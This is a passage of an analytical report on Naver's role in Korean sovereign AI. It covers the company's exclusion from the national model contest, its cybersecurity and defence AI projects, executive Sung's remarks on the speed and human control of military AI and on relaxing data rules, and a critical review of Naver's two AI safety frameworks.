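On balance, the ruling was reasonable, but the process was poor. Choi Byung-ho, director of Korea University's AI research institute, said before the decision that the model was unlikely to qualify under the call for proposals. He attributed this to Naver's strategy rather than its ability, saying the company had submitted the wrong kind of model. A company with Naver's resources could have asked about the rule or trained its own encoder. Even so, the ministry should have defined its most important requirement before using it to eliminate a team.

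### The contest and the cybersecurity model

The ministry gave the empty place to Motif. In August 2026 it eliminated Motif too, leaving SK Telecom, Upstage and LG. Choi Hyo-kyung, An Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, reported the scores:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
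| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark score but lost because of the expert and user evaluations. Kan and colleagues criticise both parts of the process, noting that users knew whose model they were testing and may have favoured famous companies. The ministry says the teams raised no objection to the final rules beforehand. It now expects to choose the two winners in early 2027 (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). In January it was aiming for the end of 2026.

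Naver returned to state-backed AI through the cybersecurity contract of September 2026. Its consortium of 33 organisations will use HyperCLOVA X for the defensive version of the model and LG's EXAONE for the attacking one, so that the developers can study how intruders behave and how to stop them. Kim Dong-won reports that the training data will include about 830 terabytes from companies and public bodies, among them the operator of Korea's nuclear plants. The consortium plans to test the model in seven sectors, including power, finance and telecoms, and to make it work on networks cut off from the internet.

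This time Naver is supplying most of the computing power, having committed 4,000 of its own Nvidia B200 chips while the government provides 256. Naver's chips are worth about 200 billion won (roughly $140 million), according to Jang Yu-mi (2026), *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*. In that interview, Naver argued that Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. The consortium intends to release the model as open source and let Korean security companies sell services based on it through Naver Cloud's marketplace. This plan is similar to what Sung proposed in 2025, except that it is for domestic security firms.

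The contract shows that the government still trusts Naver with sensitive work, but it does not reverse the January ruling. The ministry had objected to Naver's encoders, not to its language model, and security work depends mainly on text and code.

### Nvidia's model and HyperCLOVA X

Naver's partnership with Nvidia raised a more serious question about independence. In June 2026, Naver Cloud became the first Korean member of the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies helping Nvidia develop open models. Sung told Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea that the partnership would let Naver combine world-class technology with its own strengths in particular fields.

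The joint announcement of 7 June went further, saying that Naver was advancing HyperCLOVA X "by fine-tuning the NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra open model" with its own data and expertise. Nemotron 3 Ultra is Nvidia's largest open model, with 550 billion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. Taken literally, this means that at least one new HyperCLOVA X model starts from an American company's weights. That would involve the whole model, rather than the less than 2% disputed in January, and the contest's rules excluded it.

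Three days later, NAVER Cloud (2026) gave a different account. It said that it trains HyperCLOVA X "itself from scratch on its own data", separately from Nemotron, and that it owns and controls the result. It described its gain from the partnership as knowledge of how to build models, and argued that working with Nvidia makes sovereign AI "more complete".

Both statements could be true if Naver is developing two kinds of model under one name, perhaps fine-tuning Nemotron for some customers while continuing to train its own model for others. Or Nvidia may have used "fine-tuning" loosely for a project that borrows Nemotron's methods and design but not its weights. However, the announcement was joint, and it also refers to "HyperCLOVA X models based on NVIDIA Nemotron", which is hard to explain as a mistake. The 500-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X that Hyun Dae-in reported is close to Nemotron's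 size, but many large models are about that big, so the similarity doesn't show that one is based on the other.

A fine-tuned Nemotron could still pass Lee Kyung-jeon's test, because Naver could run it on its own machines, modify it and keep its data in Korea. It would be less useful for Sung's export plan. The joint announcement offers the Nemotron-based models for sovereign AI projects in Europe and the Middle East, but Sung had proposed selling to countries that did not want to depend on American technology, and some of them may not want a modified American model. They would probably need Nvidia's chips anyway, as Korea does. Nemotron also may not be the strongest base available. Kan and colleagues report that Motif's model, which the start-up trained from scratch, scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index.

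At the end of October, Lee Na-yeon still described HyperCLOVA X as a from-scratch model, and her report did not mention Nemotron. If Naver releases the weights of its next large model, outsiders can compare them with Nvidia's, as they did with the Qwen encoder.

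## Sung on safety, data rules and human control of military AI

Sung's public remarks on risk deal mostly with practical questions, such as how fast AI should act, what data it may learn from and which decisions people should keep. He addressed these questions most fully on 2 September 2026, at a seminar on trustworthy defence AI in Seoul. His employer, Naver Cloud, had launched its first team dedicated to defence, Defense Frontier, only three months earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Build a Korean Defense AI Platform*. Sung was therefore advising the armed forces on technology that his company hoped to sell them.

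### A connected military

Sung told the seminar that the armed forces should treat AI as a way to add intelligence to the whole military, not as another component for a particular weapon. He wanted to add AI to the networks that already link their units.

Kim Dong-won reported that a drone or robot in the field would send what it detects to the command system instead of keeping the information for its own use. AI there would pick out what matters from this information and from reports by sentries and other sensors. People would make the important decisions. The command system would then send the results back to units in the field, which would act on them.

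Sung was most concerned about the first step. He expected drones and robots to produce a lot of information, and said the military should check whether anyone was designing a way to get it to commanders. Otherwise each AI would have only part of the information.

He returned to the theme on 18 September at Naver Cloud's own defence seminar, where he called the force a "network of intelligence". He said that one clever person does not transform a company or an army, so getting the whole organisation to work together has to come first. Kim, who also covered this event, gives Sung's rank as 전무 (*jeonmu*), a senior grade that Korean companies often translate as "executive vice president".

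Naver demonstrated the idea with an imaginary artillery attack. The system transcribed a spoken report from a guard post and combined it with radar data and camera footage. It proposed several responses and listed the aim, likely effect, risks and forces needed for each. A second demonstration, with an unidentified ship and drones at sea, added video from nearby fishing boats.

Connecting the data is likely to be the hard part, because military systems use different formats and sit on separate networks. Naver therefore proposed leaving the data where it is and fetching only what the AI needs. It would also build an ontology, a structured description of how units, equipment and doctrine relate, so that the AI could connect a newly spotted target to nearby forces, the terrain and similar past movements.

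### Speed and human judgement

At the 2 September seminar, Sung said AI should do what it can without human involvement, while people make the final judgement. He added that safety should not be a reason to slow the AI down. Kim's own explanation is that the military loses time if a person rechecks every stage.

Sung's case is strongest on the delay that human checks add. If a warning passes through five stages and a person spends two minutes checking each, the checks take ten minutes, in which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost 17 km. If a person checks only the last stage, the drone covers just over 3 km.

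Government researchers also want more speed. Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the defence AI institute at the state-run Agency for Defense Development, said in a July speech that future wars would depend less on better weapons than on how quickly a force connects its data and makes judgements (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*). It is also not unusual in Korea to want people to make the final decision. The defence companies Hanwha Systems and LIG D&A took that position at a navy policy seminar in June, according to Choi Ran's iNews24 report.

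A person who sees only what AI has selected may be unable to judge the selection. *The Necessity and Development Direction of Military AI Utilization*, a study in Korea University's research database, lists a lack of transparency among the main problems of military AI and calls for AI that can explain its results. It also lists vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which an enemy feeds a system misleading inputs.

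Explanations would help with only part of this problem. Imagine that sensors produce 1,000 reports in an hour and the AI passes 20 to a commander, who can check them against their sources. If one of the other 980 showed that a supposed missile launcher was a bus, the commander would not see it. The commander would still make the final decision, but the AI would have selected much of the information behind it.

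Kim's reports of the two September events include no answer from Sung to this objection. Lee So-eun, a Naver Cloud director, partly answered it on 18 September, saying that AI does not choose the course of action and that commanders would see several options with the relevant doctrine and sources. This would let commanders question the reasons for an option, but it would not show them a report the AI had discarded or an option it had never generated.

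Staff could check a random sample of the discarded reports, separately from any urgent decision. This would catch some errors without delaying a response, so it is compatible with Sung's division of labour. However, a commander could still act on an error that nobody had found yet.

It is also unclear what Sung means by "final judgement". A person could approve a whole mission, choose each target or authorise each shot, with very different amounts of control in each case. The question became more pressing on 18 September, when Sung also spoke about making autonomous weapons more intelligent. He showed a simulation in which AI controlled a drone's route and manoeuvres, and said Naver had made it within weeks of entering the defence business.

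Sung said that tests with real aircraft were under way and seemed to be going well. He expected a great deal to change within months or a year or two, not three to five years. Choi Hyo-kyung, who reported the talk, noted that Naver did not disclose the type of aircraft, the timetable or who was running the tests. Her report does not quote Sung on human control of such a drone.

Park Jong-geon, another Naver Cloud director, said at the same event that AI in the field should keep working when it loses its connection, using models and data the military has already approved. Losing contact makes human control harder because a distant commander could not approve each step, although someone on the spot could still be in charge.

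Naver does accept some delay for safety. Park said that new models would not install themselves on military systems and that the armed forces would test and approve them first. Sung's remark about speed came in a discussion of how AI should operate once in use, so it does not necessarily conflict with Park's statement. It is too broad as a general rule, though, because a one-minute check may be worthwhile before a strike even if it is pointless before a drone changes course.

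### Military requirements in national models

Sung also wanted developers to build military requirements into Korea's national AI models from the start. He argued that this would save money and computing power later, compared with training a finished general model further on military data. He compared this approach to early education, and urged the Defence Ministry to send its requirements to the science ministry, which runs the contest to choose those models.

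Naver had been out of that contest since January, so the requirements would have applied to its rivals. Naver could still profit if the military later hired it to adapt or run those rivals' models.

The advice makes sense for basic abilities, such as understanding military vocabulary or reading images from drones. It works less well for secrets, which developers cannot put into a model meant for general use. On 18 September, Yoo Kyung-beom, who heads Naver Cloud's defence business, proposed that Naver train a "semi-finished" model on public and unclassified military data. Its engineers would then finish the model with classified data inside the military's closed network.

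Early training would not remove the cost of later changes either. In his 2 September talk, Sung proposed an "AI factory" that would keep improving the military's models as new data arrived and missions changed. The armed forces would decide what they needed and supply data and operational experience, while private companies supplied the training methods. Yoo wanted the military to pay for these improvements by subscription instead of buying a system once. Subscriptions would suit technology that changes every few months and give Naver a steady income. Naver hopes to spread AI agents through every area of defence by 2030, according to an earlier report by Choi Hyo-kyung, which also covers the company's small model for drones and tactical vehicles.

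### Data rules and the smart-glasses example

In an interview with Asia Business Daily on 11 August 2025, Sung said Korea had to think seriously about relaxing its data rules if it wanted sovereign AI. He said that Chinese factories collect data by requiring employees to wear smart glasses and record everything that happens. "Without data, there is no AI," he said. The English version of the interview is AI-translated, so the wording may not match his Korean exactly.

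The example fits Sung's wider view that AI needs more than text from the internet. A manual may tell a worker to fit a part, but video from the worker's viewpoint shows where the hands go, in what order, and what happens when the part sticks. Such video would be useful for training a factory robot. If Chinese companies can collect it freely and Korean companies cannot, Korea could fall behind however good its engineers are.

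Sung's example shows the kind of competition he was worried about, but it is not a policy proposal. He did not name a Chinese factory or the Korean rule he wanted to change, and he did not say whether Korean employers should be able to make their workers wear cameras.

Copying it raises obvious privacy and labour objections. An employee who may lose their job for refusing has not freely agreed. The glasses also record colleagues and private conversations, and a manager could use the video to discipline people. Workers might be helping to train the machines that replace them, without any share of the gain. Sung did not address these objections in the published interview.

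Companies could collect much of the same data with better protection by paying volunteers, blurring faces and barring managers from seeing the footage. This would cost more and produce less video, but it would test Sung's claim that the rules are the main obstacle. It is hard to say how strong his case is without knowing which rule he had in mind.

The issue also affects Naver's customers. In the interview, Sung said omnimodal AI could help people who are bad at phrasing questions. The newspaper added that such a service would become more satisfying with use, as the AI observed its users in more ways. Naver would need to learn a lot about its customers to provide this.

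The government was already sympathetic to regulatory reform in general. The *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), from the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry, lists regulatory reform and defence among twelve areas that the committee first set out in September 2025, a month after the interview. The list alone does not show whether the government would allow the kind of recording Sung described.

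### "Speed" and "trust" in government offices

Sung spoke about AI for public officials on 23 April 2026 in Sejong, Korea's administrative capital. Naver Cloud was presenting its work on a platform that lets central and local governments share AI models, training data, software tools and GPUs. Sung brought up speed again, saying that public-sector AI now needed "speed" and "trust" at the same time, and that the platform should make work efficient and consistent.

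DigitalToday's report on the talk does not include an explanation from Sung of how to earn that trust. Consistency is only part of it, since a shared system can give every office the same wrong answer, though engineers can correct the error once for everyone.

Naver also showed an agent that could research AI trends and produce a finished document from a one-sentence instruction. An official reading the document would face a milder version of the commander's problem, because they could check its sources but would not know what the agent had left out.

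Sung said in the same talk that HyperCLOVA X had recently been given a vision encoder built with Naver's own technology. The talk took place three months after the January ruling and two months before Naver published details of the encoder. DigitalToday does not quote him on the ruling.

### Naver's safety frameworks

Naver has published much more about safety than Sung has said. Neither of its two safety frameworks mentions him, so they are evidence of company policy, not of his opinions.

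Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* in June 2024 (NAVER, 2024). It covered two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. Naver defined loss of control as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave the development of biochemical weapons as an example of misuse.

To watch for loss of control, Naver aimed to assess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, because larger models usually perform better. But Naver's main model of February 2025 outperformed a larger predecessor, which showed the weakness of relying on size. The sixfold figure determined only when to test a model, and Naver set no test result that would make it stop training.

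Naver's rules on misuse were firmer. If a general-purpose model needed more safeguards, the company would not deploy it until they worked. It would open special-purpose models only to authorised users, and would not deploy any that had a high need for safeguards. Taken literally, the last rule could have excluded some military models.

For HyperCLOVA X, Naver used three Korean datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which cover sensitive questions and social bias. They were a sensible addition to English safety tests, which can miss prejudices particular to Korea. In April 2024 Naver also held a red-teaming event, in which participants tried to make language models misbehave. They looked for seven kinds of problem, including disinformation, help with cyberattacks and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The framework includes no figures for how often they succeeded.

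Naver announced the second version, *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, on 8 July 2026 at a safety forum in Seoul. Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, said the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models for tens of millions of people. Lee So-hyun (2026) reported the speech in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*.

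NAVER (2026) now sorts risks into nine categories, based on who might be harmed and how. It considers three types of harm (threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination) to each of three groups: users, other members of society and the wider AI service ecosystem. Privacy violations are not one of the three types, though Naver may deal with them under other policies.

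The level of risk then determines what Naver does:

| Type of service | Naver's response |
|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | Impact assessment before launch, then continued safety evaluations |
| Special domain, low impact | Safety measures before launch, suited to the service |
| General domain, broad use | Safety measures before launch, suited to the service |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Basic safety measures, then improvements after launch |

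"Special domain" means the areas where a service counts as high-impact AI under Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver gives no number or test score that separates high impact from low, so much depends on the judgement of its staff. The teams running each service apply the framework with guidance from an AI Safety Center that Naver set up in March 2026, and the board makes the final decision. Naver told Lee So-hyun that it had reviewed its AI Tab search service this way from design to launch.

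The new framework suits search and shopping better than Sung's defence work. It does not mention military uses, although Naver published it on 7 July, the same date its news page gives for the company's plan to develop a defence model with the aircraft maker KAI. The AI Basic Act does little to fill this gap, because it exempts certain AI developed solely for defence or national security. Naver may have separate rules for military projects, but the framework does not describe any.

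Naver has also dropped loss of control as a category, along with the quarterly reviews and the sixfold trigger. It acknowledges that agents now reason and act for themselves within limits set by users, and promises to look at new risks as they appear. Dropping the category is still a step backwards, because people have more reason to plan for losing control of AI when it acts without waiting for instructions.

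Sung's own view of that danger is unknown. The reports of his 2026 talks and the August 2025 interview include no comments from him on loss of control, catastrophic risk, superintelligence or the AI Basic Act.
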